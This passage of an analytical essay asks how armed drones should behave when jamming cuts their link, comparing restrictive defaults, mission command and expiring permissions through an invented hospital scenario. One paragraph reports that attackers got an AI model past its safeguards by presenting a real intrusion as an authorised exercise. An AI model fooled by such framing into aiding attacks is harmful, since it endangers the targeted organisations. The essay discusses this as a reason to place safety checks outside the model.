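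The argument from outdated information is stronger. Headquarters can tell even an inattentive operator about a ceasefire or a new no-fire area. When the link fails, those updates can no longer reach the drone, however good or bad the operator is.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. It says people cannot gain even a basic understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time adds little after about seven. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so they may not apply well to someone choosing a target. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

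With no link, nobody can use the five seconds. The proposal would therefore forbid the hypothetical drone from starting a new engagement unless a commander had waived the rule beforehand. It would not help with the launcher that the operator chose at 07:50, because even careful thought then could not have revealed that a hospital would move at 10:00.

A person can stay involved over a poor link. The group quotes an earlier remark by Scharre that operators need only authorize a weapon's targets, not steer it. A link too weak for video might still carry a target's coordinates to the operator and a yes or no back. Designers could avoid grounding vehicles too often by applying the restrictive default only when even that exchange fails.

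### A lost-link routine, second by second

To follow any such rule, a vehicle needs a precise test for having lost contact and a list of things to do next. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, give an unusually clear example. They wrote a safety program for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for small rotorcraft, as a test case for better ways of certifying software. Their drone flies a surveillance mission, so the program controls only where it goes. It works like this:

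1. The drone and its ground station exchange short "heartbeat" messages. If the drone receives none for 3 seconds, the program treats the link as lost.
2. The drone flies to a rally point, a safe place that staff chose before the flight, and waits there.
3. It tries for 5 seconds to reconnect.
4. If it fails, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission.
5. If it succeeds, the program adds one to a count of failures and the drone resumes its mission. Once the count reaches three, the drone goes home anyway.

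If the rally point were a minute's flight away, a drone whose link stayed down would turn for home 68 seconds after the last heartbeat.

The 3-second wait keeps one dropped message from interrupting a mission. Staff can place the rally point within sight of the ground station, so that flying there may restore the link. Without the count, a link that keeps failing and recovering could send the drone back and forth until its battery ran low. These numbers suit a small drone that stays near its operators.

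Shankar and colleagues let their drone resume its mission as soon as the link returns, without first checking whether its stored limits have changed. An armed drone would need at least that check. Reconnecting is the invented drone's first chance to receive the entry for the school, so it should download every change before it regains permission to fire.

The routine also depends on a correct map. Shankar and colleagues assume that staff have drawn the drone's geofences (the boundaries it must stay inside) correctly and put the rally points within them. Their tools check the program's requirements for gaps and contradictions, but this can't reveal that someone moved a boundary after take-off.

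### Why flying home can be the riskier choice

Even this simple drone has several "safe" responses. If it loses GPS for 3 seconds, it hovers for 5, and if the signal doesn't return, it goes back to the last waypoint it completed and lands there. It avoids the rally point because nobody knows whether GPS works there. It flies home when its battery is low and lands immediately when the battery is nearly empty. When several things go wrong together, the program responds to the battery first, then GPS, then geofence breaches and finally lost communications. A jammer that blocked both radio and GPS would therefore make the drone land near its last waypoint. That is sensible for a survey drone over friendly ground, but in a war the enemy might capture it.

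This is a problem for the view that a vehicle out of contact should take "the most restrictive option", because there may not be one. One behaviour is clearly more restrictive than another if it allows only some of what the other allows. By that test, a drone that may not fire is more restricted than an otherwise identical drone that may. But the test cannot rank circling, flying home and landing, because each involves doing something the others avoid. Each also relies on different stored data, as the table shows.

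| Behaviour without firing | What could go wrong | Stored data it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep patrolling | The drone enters airspace that has since closed | Airspace measures for the whole search area |
| Circle in one place | Artillery starts firing through that airspace, or fuel runs low | Measures for that block and their end times |
| Fly home | Friendly air defences fire on a drone in a closed corridor | The return corridor and the state of the airfield |
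| Land at once | The drone hits someone, or the enemy captures it | A map of safe landing places |

Suppose staff close the hypothetical drone's return corridor at 09:30 so that artillery can fire through it from 09:45. If the drone turns for home at 08:02 and the flight takes half an hour, it lands more than an hour before the firing starts. If it instead circles until 09:30 in case the link returns, it flies home through the shelling. Waiting gives the stored route another hour and a half to become outdated, even though it looks like the more cautious choice.

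Some vehicles cannot return to base. A loitering munition that stops searching for targets still has to come down somewhere, and unless it can assess the ground below it, people have to choose the place before launch.

### Separate rules for firing and for moving

Supporters of restriction can answer by treating weapon release and movement separately. A drone can always hold its fire, and it needs no stored map to do so. An aircraft in flight has no such option for movement, since it must either keep flying or come down. Designers can therefore agree that the most restrictive rule for weapons is to hold fire, even if they disagree about whether to adopt it. They can treat movement as an ordinary safety problem and compare the risks of several routes.

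In the invented example, the drone would lose permission to fire at 08:00, or a few seconds later, once it had confirmed the break. It would then go to a rally point, try to reconnect and fly home. By 11:00 it would be on the ground, with the hospital unharmed and the launcher still in action. The two restrictions needn't start together, either. The drone could stop firing immediately but keep patrolling and recording for a while in case the link came back. (A related proposal is to withdraw permissions in stages.)

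Headquarters can do a good deal to make the drone's movement safer, because it can still talk to everyone else. Staff cannot tell the drone that its corridor is closing, but they know its route because they loaded it. They can keep the corridor open until the drone lands, or tell air defence crews to expect it.

This works only if the drone is predictable, which favours a short, fixed routine like the one for ArduCopter over a program that plans its own route. But Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an enemy who can predict an autonomous system's behaviour can exploit it. An enemy who learned the return route, for example, could wait beside it. Staff could load a different route for each flight, but if thirty drones lost contact at once, the commander might have to hold thirty corridors open while the artillery waited.

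Defensive weapons fit this scheme less well, because holding fire may let a missile through. The Department of Defense and Americans for Responsible Innovation make exceptions for defences that have to react very quickly. The exception is easier to justify for a battery that protects a town than for a gun that protects only an uncrewed boat, because if the boat loses its link and does not fire, the navy may lose the boat but no crew.

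A missile already in flight when the link fails must come down somewhere, so aborting the strike makes sense only if the alternative impact point is safer than the target. If someone checked the target ten minutes ago and nobody has checked the abort point since the morning, the target may well be the safer choice two minutes from impact.

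## The case for carrying on under the last orders

Under the restrictive default, the drone in the example is back at its airfield by 11:00 and the launcher is still in action. Armies expect units that lose contact to keep working towards what the commander wanted, so an infantry lieutenant whose radio failed at 08:00 would probably be criticised for marching the platoon home. Some officers think machines should do the same as those units.

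This way of giving orders is called mission command. The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), since replaced, traces it to the German *Auftragstaktik*, which bound officers and sergeants to do whatever the situation required "as they personally saw it". The central element of mission command is the commander's intent, a statement of the result the commander wants and the key tasks needed to achieve it. The intent matters most when the original plan has failed or nobody can reach headquarters.

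Drones lose contact far more often than platoons do. CSIS calls the continuous link to an operator a "tether" and the critical weakness shared by today's unmanned systems. In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the link within minutes. A drone that abandoned its mission whenever it lost contact would rarely finish one, and the enemy could protect any area by jamming it. Ukrainian and Russian systems therefore increasingly switch to onboard programming and continue until the link returns or the mission is over.

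Jamming weakens the argument that silence should cancel permission to fire, because silence over a jammed link isn't evidence that the commander has changed their mind. If the commander expected jamming from 08:00, the order was meant to cover the hours after 08:00. Silence leaves the drone's orders unchanged, as it did for Cold War bomber crews, but the drone's orders, unlike theirs, are to attack.

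### Corbett's reconnaissance drones

Matthew Corbett, a lieutenant colonel at the Army Cyber Institute, worked out what this could mean in practice. Corbett (2025), in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a ground unit that has to find certain enemy systems so that artillery can destroy them. Before launch, staff load each drone with its key tasks, a ranked list of targets and the areas where those targets are likely to be. Jamming soon cuts the links, and each drone then follows a fixed sequence:

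1. It reverts to the key tasks in its memory.
2. It flies to the search areas in the order listed. If the enemy has blocked GPS too, it estimates its position from motion sensors and by mapping its surroundings.
3. In each area, its software scans the video for objects of the listed types.
4. If it finds one, it calculates the object's grid coordinates.
5. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until the link returns.
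6. It sends the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same task again or a new one.

Corbett wrote that the underlying capabilities existed but that no single military drone combined them.

Returning towards the operator is the most valuable step for a vehicle with outdated limits. Suppose the drone in the invented example finds the launcher at 11:00 and needs 15 minutes to get back into radio range. At 11:15, staff check the coordinates against the current no-strike list, find the school on it and refuse the strike. The drone still carries the wrong list, but people with the right one now make the decision. The drawback is that the launcher may fire or drive off during those 15 minutes.

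The check depends on accurate coordinates. Without GPS, errors in the drone's position build up, and an error of 400 metres could make a launcher 200 metres from the school appear to be 600 metres away, outside the no-fire area. Sending a picture with the coordinates would help.

Corbett's drones may carry weapons, but his example doesn't require them to fire. He acknowledges that the coordinates would probably lead to lethal action by other units, and he says that using lethal force without explicit human approval raises questions about identification, especially where civilians live. His example therefore supports continuing to fly and search much more strongly than continuing to attack. A commander can separate the two because autonomy in particular functions doesn't make a whole system autonomous, as Annett and Giordano (2025) point out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed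 Conflict*.

James Sturim, writing in *The Modern War Journal* (2026), also wants machines to act like trained soldiers who follow intent, and his suggestions are similarly mild. His example is a system waiting for a "go" signal that never comes. Conventional software would halt, but Sturim would have the machine consider several explanations, such as broken equipment or an injured operator, then test its own systems, try other channels and perhaps move to keep a view of the area. These steps would all stay within limits set beforehand, and none involves firing without the signal.

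### Written limits for machines that attack

Petraeus and Flanagan go further and want machines to keep fighting. They expect armies to build formations of air, ground and sea vehicles that coordinate with each other and continue an offensive when jamming cuts the links across a whole sector. They think the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose.

Under this proposal, the commander would specify before the mission which actions the machines may take, which they may not, and what they should do in conditions nobody anticipated, so that they aren't left to work out what the commander meant. The constraints would include geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets and criteria for aborting. For example, a commander might let the machines strike armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a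 hospital or school.

The rule in that example works surprisingly well for the invented drone. The launcher is 200 metres from a school, and nobody can confirm the shot while the link is down, so the requirement for confirmation becomes a ban on firing. The drone wouldn't need the update about the hospital, as long as its map marked the building as a school. If the hospital had moved into an unmarked warehouse instead, the rule would not have protected it.

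The combat evidence for carrying on is weaker than the argument for it. Petraeus and Flanagan describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade used only unmanned systems, with ground vehicles laying mines and firing on Russian positions while drones watched and bombed. Jamming brought down none of them, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. But people controlled these machines remotely throughout. The assault shows that a force can attack without exposing soldiers, but it supports protecting communication links more than fighting on without them. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that are remotely controlled.

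Carrying on under the last orders is also in tension with their view that humans should decide when to escalate and whether a strike helps or harms political aims. If a ceasefire began at 09:30, a strike at 11:00 could wreck it, and a drone following its last orders would make that strike without anyone having considered its political effects. Their time limits and abort criteria would help only if the commander had foreseen a ceasefire or set a short enough limit.

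In March 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan complained that the US had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and no major command assigned to write it. The Pentagon has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Petraeus praised the new command but said the country had to prepare rapidly (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*).

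### Setting the restrictions before launch

Brennan Deveraux, an Army strategist at the US Army War College, argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. On this view, losing the link doesn't remove human judgement from an attack, because the commander exercised that judgement while planning it.

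The framework has four parts. Operators would need certification, and policy would determine which commanders may release which weapons. Those commanders would set restrictions for each mission, and investigators would look into any strike that went wrong. The restrictions matter most for a vehicle out of contact. Deveraux suggests a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. It would also cover permitted targets, which could differ by weapon and by phase of the operation.

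The table applies three of these restrictions to the invented drone, along with Petraeus and Flanagan's 500-metre rule. The settings are invented.

| Restriction | Setting | Result at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement area | The northern district | The launcher is inside it, so the drone may fire |
| Target type | Rocket launchers | The launcher matches, so the drone may fire |
| Time without human contact | Two hours | Permission ended at 10:00, so the drone holds fire |
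| Distance from hospitals and schools | Human confirmation within 500 metres | The drone holds fire if its map marks the school |

The first two restrictions keep the drone out of other districts and away from ambulances and buses, but they do not change when conditions around the target change. The time limit protects the hospital in this case only because it is short enough. If the commander had set it at four hours, the drone could still fire at 11:00.

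Deveraux's idea of an aerial minefield shows how much a plan can depend on a communications link without anyone noticing. Loitering munitions would circle over an area and attack only certain targets, such as tracked vehicles. Unlike ordinary mines, they would have an off switch, so a commander could open the area to friendly or neutral traffic. But Deveraux would also let them operate on their own where communications are poor, and the off switch would not work there. If the plan changed and a friendly column entered the area, it would face the same danger as in an ordinary minefield, and the munitions could also chase it. A time limit loaded before launch could partly replace the switch.

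### Weapons that nobody can call back

Armed forces already use many weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, traces their history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. In 1943 the US Navy began using a torpedo called Fido, which listened for German submarines and steered towards them by itself. Heat-seeking missiles followed in the 1950s. One later bomb, the CBU-105, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own target within seconds, and supervising them all would take 40 operators.

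Work concludes that once a person has decided on a lawful attack, a weapon may complete the remaining steps without further oversight, within authorised limits of space and time. He warns that requiring real-time supervision everywhere could lead commanders to use cruder, unguided weapons that harm more civilians. If the drone goes home, for instance, the commander may shell the launcher instead. That warning is weaker when the drone's limits are outdated, because the artillery's headquarters has the current no-strike list and can see that the school is on it.

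Commanders can accept a missile they cannot recall because someone checked the target shortly before launch and little is likely to change during a short flight. The invented drone meets neither condition well. By 11:00 it has been out of contact for three hours, and if its orders are to attack any launcher in the district, nobody has checked the surroundings of this one.

Longer flights also widen the search. The Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the flight time. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles, and within four times that area after an hour. In a larger area, the missile may come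 across more ships that nobody considered before launch. The Navy never fired this missile in combat and has since retired it.

A weapon called LOCAAS was more like the invented drone. Its developers designed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it. According to Work, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

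The risk doesn't depend only on how long a weapon is out of contact, though. The CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was made to sit on a deep seabed and release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could wait far longer than LOCAAS could fly, yet Work rates its risk as extremely low. There were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews would know where the minefields were. Long periods out of contact are easier to accept where little can change than in a town where a field hospital is retreating from the fighting.

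### Troops who lose their cover

Stopping can also kill people on the vehicle's own side. Deveraux describes a "drone bubble", a swarm of small drones that protects soldiers by flying into enemy drones and aircraft. An operator would supervise the swarm from a tablet. If the enemy attacked and the unit needed every soldier to fight, the commander could release the operator from that job, and the swarm would continue by itself. Drones that landed whenever supervision stopped would leave the soldiers unprotected during the attack.

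This is a strong argument for carrying on, because many of the targets would be other drones, the area is small and the people in danger are known. The swarm could still make mistakes. If headquarters sends a medical helicopter through the bubble after the link fails, the swarm's copy of the airspace measures won't include the flight. Deveraux admits that telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones may be difficult, especially if the enemy uses electronic countermeasures. Planners could reduce the danger by letting the swarm attack only small drones once it is out of contact.

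The argument weakens when protecting troops means bombing buildings. Deveraux says that soldiers can accept less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning their position. That may be right, but urgency also makes it easy to act on bad information, as the Kunduz strike showed. A drone covering a platoon could reasonably be allowed to keep attacking anyone it can reliably identify as firing at the platoon, without also being allowed to attack a building 500 metres away.

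### Changes that intent cannot reveal

The main objection to this view is that a machine can't tell from the commander's intent which boundary has moved, because boundaries often depend on where other people are. A lieutenant who knows that the purpose is to stop rocket fire can work out a good deal that the orders left out, but not that headquarters has moved a fire line two kilometres, or that a friendly company is now behind the next ridge.

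Soldiers face this problem too, but they can ask the platoon next to them, talk to residents or hold fire because something looks wrong. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, describes mission command as resting on highly proficient units and on leaders who share an ethos and a way of fighting. A drone with a ranked list of targets has little of that proficiency or shared ethos.

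The proposals for machines give up much of what makes mission command distinctive. The Army's 2012 manual contrasts mission command with "detailed command", and a list of permitted actions, prohibited actions and abort criteria looks much more like detailed command. Such a list may well be safer for software, but it means that the soldiers' record of acting well on their own is weak evidence of how well the machines will do.

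Supporters can reply that military planners often know what is likely to change and can load the alternatives, which they call branches, in advance. If artillery is due to start firing through a corridor at 09:45, the drone can carry that closure from take-off and apply it at that time. If staff know that the field hospital may have to retreat, they can find out which buildings it might use and protect all of them from the start. Three circles with a radius of 500 metres cover about 2.4 square kilometres, or 12% of a district of 20 square kilometres. The drone would lose some chances to hit launchers, but it wouldn't need to receive the hospital's new address.

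The number of branches can stay manageable. Ten changes that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, but if each one only closes a separate circular area, the drone needs just ten simple rules. Combinations matter when changes affect each other, as when two closed corridors leave only one way home. Branches also shorten the messages that must get through jamming. Headquarters can choose among eight stored plans by sending only three bits, plus the data needed to prove the message is genuine.

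None of this covers a change that nobody forecast. Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to tell machines what to do in unexpected conditions, but the machine has to detect those conditions first. When a boundary has moved only in a database at headquarters, the machine's only warning is the time since its last update.

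## The case for permissions that expire in steps

On a middle view between stopping and carrying on, each of a drone's permissions expires after its own length of time without an update. Permission to film a street and permission to bomb it rest on different facts, and those facts go out of date at different speeds. If a hospital moves into the street, that rules out the bombing but hardly affects whether the drone may film.

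Under this scheme, headquarters gives the drone a set of permissions, each of which ends at a set time or when a set condition is met, unless headquarters renews it. While the link works, renewals arrive every few minutes and the expiry times have no effect. When the link fails, the renewals stop and the drone loses its permissions one by one, normally starting with permission to fire. The two views described so far are extreme versions of this scheme. A drone that must stop firing as soon as it loses contact has a firing permission with a lifetime of zero, and a drone that carries on under its last orders has one that lasts as long as its fuel.

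### Four checks before each action

Each permission can be a short record with four entries: the time of issue, the version of the no-strike and control-measure data behind it, the area it covers and its expiry. Before each action, the drone checks all four:

1. **Issue time.** Has headquarters sent a later message that cancels or replaces this permission?
2. **Data version.** Does the drone hold the same version of the data that headquarters used when it gave the permission?
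3. **Area.** Do the drone, the target and the effects of the weapon all fall inside the area?
4. **Expiry.** Will the permission still be valid when the action ends? For a missile that flies for 90 seconds, this means the moment of impact.

If any check fails, the drone tries the next action on a list: firing, tracking a target, filming, then flying its planned route. Permission for the last action must never expire, because an aircraft in flight has to go somewhere. The drone should run the checks just before it acts, since a launcher may have left the area after the drone selected it.

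Expiry should count from when staff last confirmed the data. If they renew a permission at 09:00 using a list that nobody has updated since 18:00 the day before, the renewed permission relies on information that is already 15 hours old. Even this rule would not catch an error like the one behind the Minab strike, where the record had been wrong for a decade.

The program that runs the checks should be separate from the software that recognises targets. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for this in a Modern War Institute article, using an example from cybersecurity. In 2025 attackers got past an AI model's safeguards by presenting a real intrusion as an authorised exercise, then used the model to carry out most of an attack on about thirty organisations. A safeguard inside a model can fail together with the model, so Oktenli wants the checks outside it, ideally anchored in hardware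 that the model does not control.

He also points out that checking actions one at a time can miss serious harm caused by a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose the drone may no longer fire but may still follow vehicles and send their coordinates to an artillery battery. If the battery fires at whatever coordinates it receives, the drone can still cause the strike that the expiry of its permission to fire was meant to prevent. Permission to send coordinates therefore needs a condition too, such as requiring a person at the battery to check them against the current no-strike list.

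### Leases, and what headquarters can promise

Computing uses a similar kind of expiring permission. Computers often keep local copies of files from a central server because these are faster to read, but a copy may be outdated if someone has changed the original. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server attach a lease to each copy. With a ten-second lease, a computer can use its copy for ten seconds without checking with the server. After that it has to contact the server, which extends the lease or sends the new version.

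During the lease, the server may not change the file without the holder's approval. If it cannot reach the holder, it waits for the lease to run out before making the change. A network failure can therefore delay a change, but a computer with a valid lease never reads an outdated file.

Headquarters can make the same guarantee for changes that it controls. Besides holding a drone's return corridor open, staff can keep a friendly patrol out of the district until the drone's permission to fire there has ended, or negotiate a ceasefire that starts a few minutes later. To do this, they need a record of every permission they have issued and of which vehicles are out of contact.

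They cannot make a field hospital wait for a permission to expire, however. For changes that begin outside headquarters, an expiring permission works more like the internet's address records, which Gray and Cheriton contrast with leases. Each record has a "time-to-live", during which a computer may reuse an address that its owner may already have changed. Similarly, a 30-minute firing permission limits how long the drone can act on outdated information, but the hospital is in danger until the permission expires. Headquarters can at least tell the hospital's staff when that will be, so they can choose a safer time to move.

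Long permissions inconvenience the drone's own side. A drone that reserves a block of airspace for four hours but spends ten minutes in it makes the artillery wait unnecessarily to fire through that airspace. Gray and Cheriton describe the same problem, which they call false sharing, when a computer holds a lease on a file it isn't using while others wait for it.

Leases also work only if the clocks roughly agree. A server whose clock runs fast may change a file too early, and a holder whose clock runs slow may go on using a lease that has ended. The opposite errors only create extra messages. For the drone, ordinary drift hardly matters, because a clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts less than half a second in six hours. Deliberate interference is more dangerous. If the drone sets its clock by GPS, an enemy who fakes the signal could extend every permission by an hour by setting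 the clock back that much.

Gray and Cheriton note that clocks need not show the same time if the server states the lease as a duration and the clocks' drift has a known limit. A drone could likewise count 30 minutes on an internal timer that no radio signal can reset. It should start counting when it asks for a renewal, not when the answer arrives, so that a delayed answer cannot make the permission last longer.

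### Why one good signal should not restore everything

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, published in 2026, Oktenli asks how a weapon should regain a permission it has lost. He describes a loitering munition whose link drops while its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly reduces what the munition may do. But if it is badly designed, it restores every permission as soon as a clean position update arrives or the link briefly returns. An enemy who can cause either event has some control over when the munition may fire.

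His answer is to withdraw permissions immediately and restore them slowly. Designers would first list the conditions for each kind of action, such as healthy sensors, a reliable position, recent data and a target outside protected areas. If a condition fails, the permission ends at once. To regain it, the vehicle needs good evidence that lasts for some time, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. The restored permission is valid only for the evidence it was based on, so if the target track or the software version changes before the shot, the vehicle has to qualify again.

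Thermostats similarly turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, because with a single threshold it would keep switching on and off. If the evidence hovered around a single threshold, a weapon could gain and lose permission to fire several times a minute, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

One clean reading proves little. Suppose, hypothetically, that each one-second reading during an attack has a 10% chance of looking clean by accident. A rule that restores permission after one clean reading then has a 99.8% chance of restoring it wrongly within a minute. Requiring five clean readings in a row cuts that chance to about 1 in 2,000. But this assumes that the readings are independent, and an enemy who can fake one reading can probably fake five. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor is therefore better evidence than a longer run of readings from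 the same one.

A signed message from headquarters is much stronger evidence than a sensor reading, because a valid signature almost never appears by accident. One complete renewal could reasonably restore permission to fire, as long as the drone has also received every update it missed and its sensors are working. Regaining the radio signal should not restore any permissions by itself.

If one lost heartbeat cancels permission to fire and recovery takes 30 seconds of clean signal, an enemy can keep the weapon from firing indefinitely by jamming for one second in every 30. Expiry times prevent this as long as losing the link does not itself cancel any permission. If the permission lasts 30 minutes and is renewed every minute, the enemy would have to block about 30 renewals in a row. Hours of jamming would still outlast the firing permission, though Oktenli would let the weapon keep functions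 that don't depend on the missing evidence, such as navigating and relaying data.

Oktenli doesn't recommend a single recovery time, because a short-range defence under mass attack cannot wait as long as a munition circling near civilians. He reports no trials of the rule, but he describes how to test it. Testers would attack the weapon's sensors and communications and plot its permissions over time. They would check whether permissions shrink when they should, whether a brief interval of clean signals restores too many of them, and whether pulses of jamming make the weapon switch back and forth. Department of Defense test procedures already call for electronic attack and degraded conditions, but Oktenli says they don't explicitly make permissions over time a standard measurement.

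### Orders with time-outs built in

Naval Postgraduate School researchers Brutzman, Blais and Wu have come closer to working software in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020), a project with the weapons maker Raytheon. They wrote mission orders in a structured language that officers and machines can both read. Each order divides a mission into phases, and each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, such as an actual or imminent breach of a constraint. An exception can send the vehicle into a phase where it holds and waits for instructions. The constraints can include safe zones, periods during which a permission applies, and time-outs for delegated authority, which are a form of expiring permission.

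A computer can check orders this simple in full, and very quickly. A mission with eight phases has at most 6,561 combinations of results if each phase runs once. Phases that repeat need a stopping condition, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, or the vehicle could repeat them forever.

Brutzman and colleagues worked through four missions, including one in which a hospital ship appears to be emitting a warship's signals. An enemy has planted the signals to provoke an attack. Robots that react directly to the signals attack the ship, while those that must compare the signals with other evidence and get human approval hold their fire, report the threat and search for the real attacker. Restoring permission after one good reading carries the same danger, because a single strong signal can be false.

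The team used logic queries to look for contradictions in the orders and a simulator to rehearse the missions. It left automated testing of every branch, and trials with real vehicles, for later. Such checks can establish that an order contains a time-out and that the vehicle has somewhere to go afterwards, but not whether the time-out should be 20 minutes or two hours.

Meyer and Schulte's *Conditional Behavior* (2021), a human factors conference paper, is about how people can delegate behaviour to unmanned vehicles whose datalink is only selectively available. An operator who expected a gap in contact from 08:00 to 08:40, for example, could use this kind of delegation to tell the drone what to do if the launcher moved, if it stayed where it was, or if the gap lasted longer than planned. The operator could also use the planned gap to set an expiry time, letting permissions run until shortly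 after contact should have resumed.

A vehicle can prepare before a permission expires. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish two kinds of planning in self-driving cars. A reactive planner switches to a fallback after it detects a problem. A proactive planner keeps several responses available while the outcome is still uncertain. For example, it may approach a junction at a speed that lets the car either continue or stop, depending on whether another car turns.

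A reactive drone would respond only at 08:30, when it could no longer fire. A proactive one would start planning at 08:00 and might stop following a launcher while it still had time to return to radio range for a renewal. Zheng and colleagues find that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively but increasingly plan ahead for uncertainty about other road users. A missed update is more like the behaviour of other road users than an internal fault, because the drone can anticipate a change but cannot detect whether one has happened.

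### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Staff can add an unverified site to the no-strike list early, but only senior command can remove a site. Vehicles could treat updates similarly, applying tighter constraints at once but requiring further confirmation before applying looser ones.

Suppose headquarters numbers its updates. Update 41 forbids firing near the school, and update 42 opens the whole district to fire except where earlier updates forbid it. If jamming blocks update 41 and the drone applies update 42 anyway, its rules will let it fire near the school. The drone should therefore apply an update that loosens its constraints only when it has every earlier update. It can apply one that tightens them even when earlier updates are missing, because the worst likely result is that it holds fire somewhere it need not.

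Some updates add one restriction and remove another. When a field hospital moves from a warehouse to a school, headquarters moves the no-fire circle with it. The drone can start protecting the school immediately and keep protecting the warehouse until headquarters confirms that the last patients have left. Keeping both buildings off limits for a while is a small added restriction that protects anyone still at the old site.

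The same reasoning could apply to a ban on firing that has a scheduled end. A drone out of contact might miss an extension of the ban, so it would treat the scheduled end as a loosening of its constraints and keep the ban until it regained contact. This approach suits bans on firing better than airspace closures, because a drone that kept treating a reopened corridor as closed might have no way home.

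For defensive weapons, which can cost lives by holding fire, designers might reasonably accept a loosening on less evidence.

### Forged and repeated updates

If vehicles apply restrictions readily, an enemy has a reason to forge them. A fake no-fire area around a rocket launcher would protect it and take very little effort to create. Updates that tighten restrictions may need fewer approvals at headquarters, but they need proof of origin as much as updates that loosen them.

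Brutzman and colleagues propose that headquarters digitally sign each message with a secret key and that the vehicle check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. They would also encrypt the messages to keep them private and compress them for slow links.

A signature alone does not show that a message is new. An enemy could record a genuine permission at 07:00 and transmit it again at 11:00 with its signature still valid. The four checks stop the simplest version of this attack, because the old permission has expired or refers to an outdated data version. To make replay harder, the drone can include a random number in each renewal request and accept only a reply that contains the same number, so that it rejects recordings of earlier replies.

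An enemy might also let renewals through and block the updates that tighten limits. Encryption makes the two kinds of message harder to tell apart, and checking the data version provides a second defence. If a renewal requires version 118 and the drone has only version 117, the mismatch shows that data are missing, and the drone cannot use the renewal until they arrive.

Brutzman and colleagues warn that missing even one message could undermine everything a vehicle does afterwards. They suggest recording all messages sent and received in a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter unnoticed. For one headquarters and one drone, numbering the messages would probably reveal gaps just as well. A blockchain would be more useful to investigators who needed to prove which orders a commander had given, for example after an enemy captured a robot and used it to attack a neutral ship.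 Neither method corrects a list that was already wrong when staff signed it.

### A six-hour patrol that loses its link at hour two

In this invented example, a drone takes off at 06:00 for a patrol that ends at 12:00, followed by a half-hour flight home. Its last renewal arrives at 08:00, just before jamming cuts the link. The permission lifetimes below are illustrative.

| Permission | Lifetime after last renewal | Ends at | What could make it wrong |
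|---|---|---|---|
| Firing in the northern district | 30 minutes | 08:30 | A new protected site, friendly troops or a ceasefire |
| Tracking a vehicle away from the planned route | 90 minutes | 09:30 | Newly closed airspace off the route |
| Sensing from the planned route | 4 hours | 12:00 | A new limit on where the drone may film |
| Moving along the planned route and home | 4 hours 30 minutes | 12:30 | An emergency that forces headquarters to break its promise to keep the route clear |

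At 08:20 the drone finds a launcher. All four checks pass, so it may fire. At 08:50 it finds another launcher, which is driving away. The drone's permission to fire has ended, but it may follow and film the launcher until 09:30, when it has to return to its route.

At 11:00 the drone sees the launcher 200 metres from the school. It has had no permission to fire for two and a half hours, so the hospital is safe even though the drone doesn't know about it. The drone films the launcher and continues to a point on its route where the jamming is weaker. At 11:15 it regains contact, sends the pictures and downloads every update it has missed. Staff then refuse a strike on this launcher but can renew the drone's permission to fire elsewhere in the district.

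Under the strict restrictive default, the drone would have lost permission to fire at 08:00 and missed its chance to fire at 08:20. Under its last orders, it could have fired near the hospital at 11:00. The timing favours the middle view, because the hospital arrived 90 minutes after the firing permission ended. If the hospital had moved in at 08:10, next to the launcher the drone found at 08:20, the drone could have passed all four checks and still hit the hospital.

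Expiry times might also encourage hasty shots. If planning software gets credit only for destroying launchers, firing at a doubtful target at 08:29 may score better than not firing. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the same certainty about a target until the permission expires.

### Where the expiry times could come from

The 30 minutes in the table is a guess. Ending permission at once, or letting it last as long as the fuel, also requires a guess about how quickly the limits change. An explicit number has the advantage that staff can compare it with experience and correct it.

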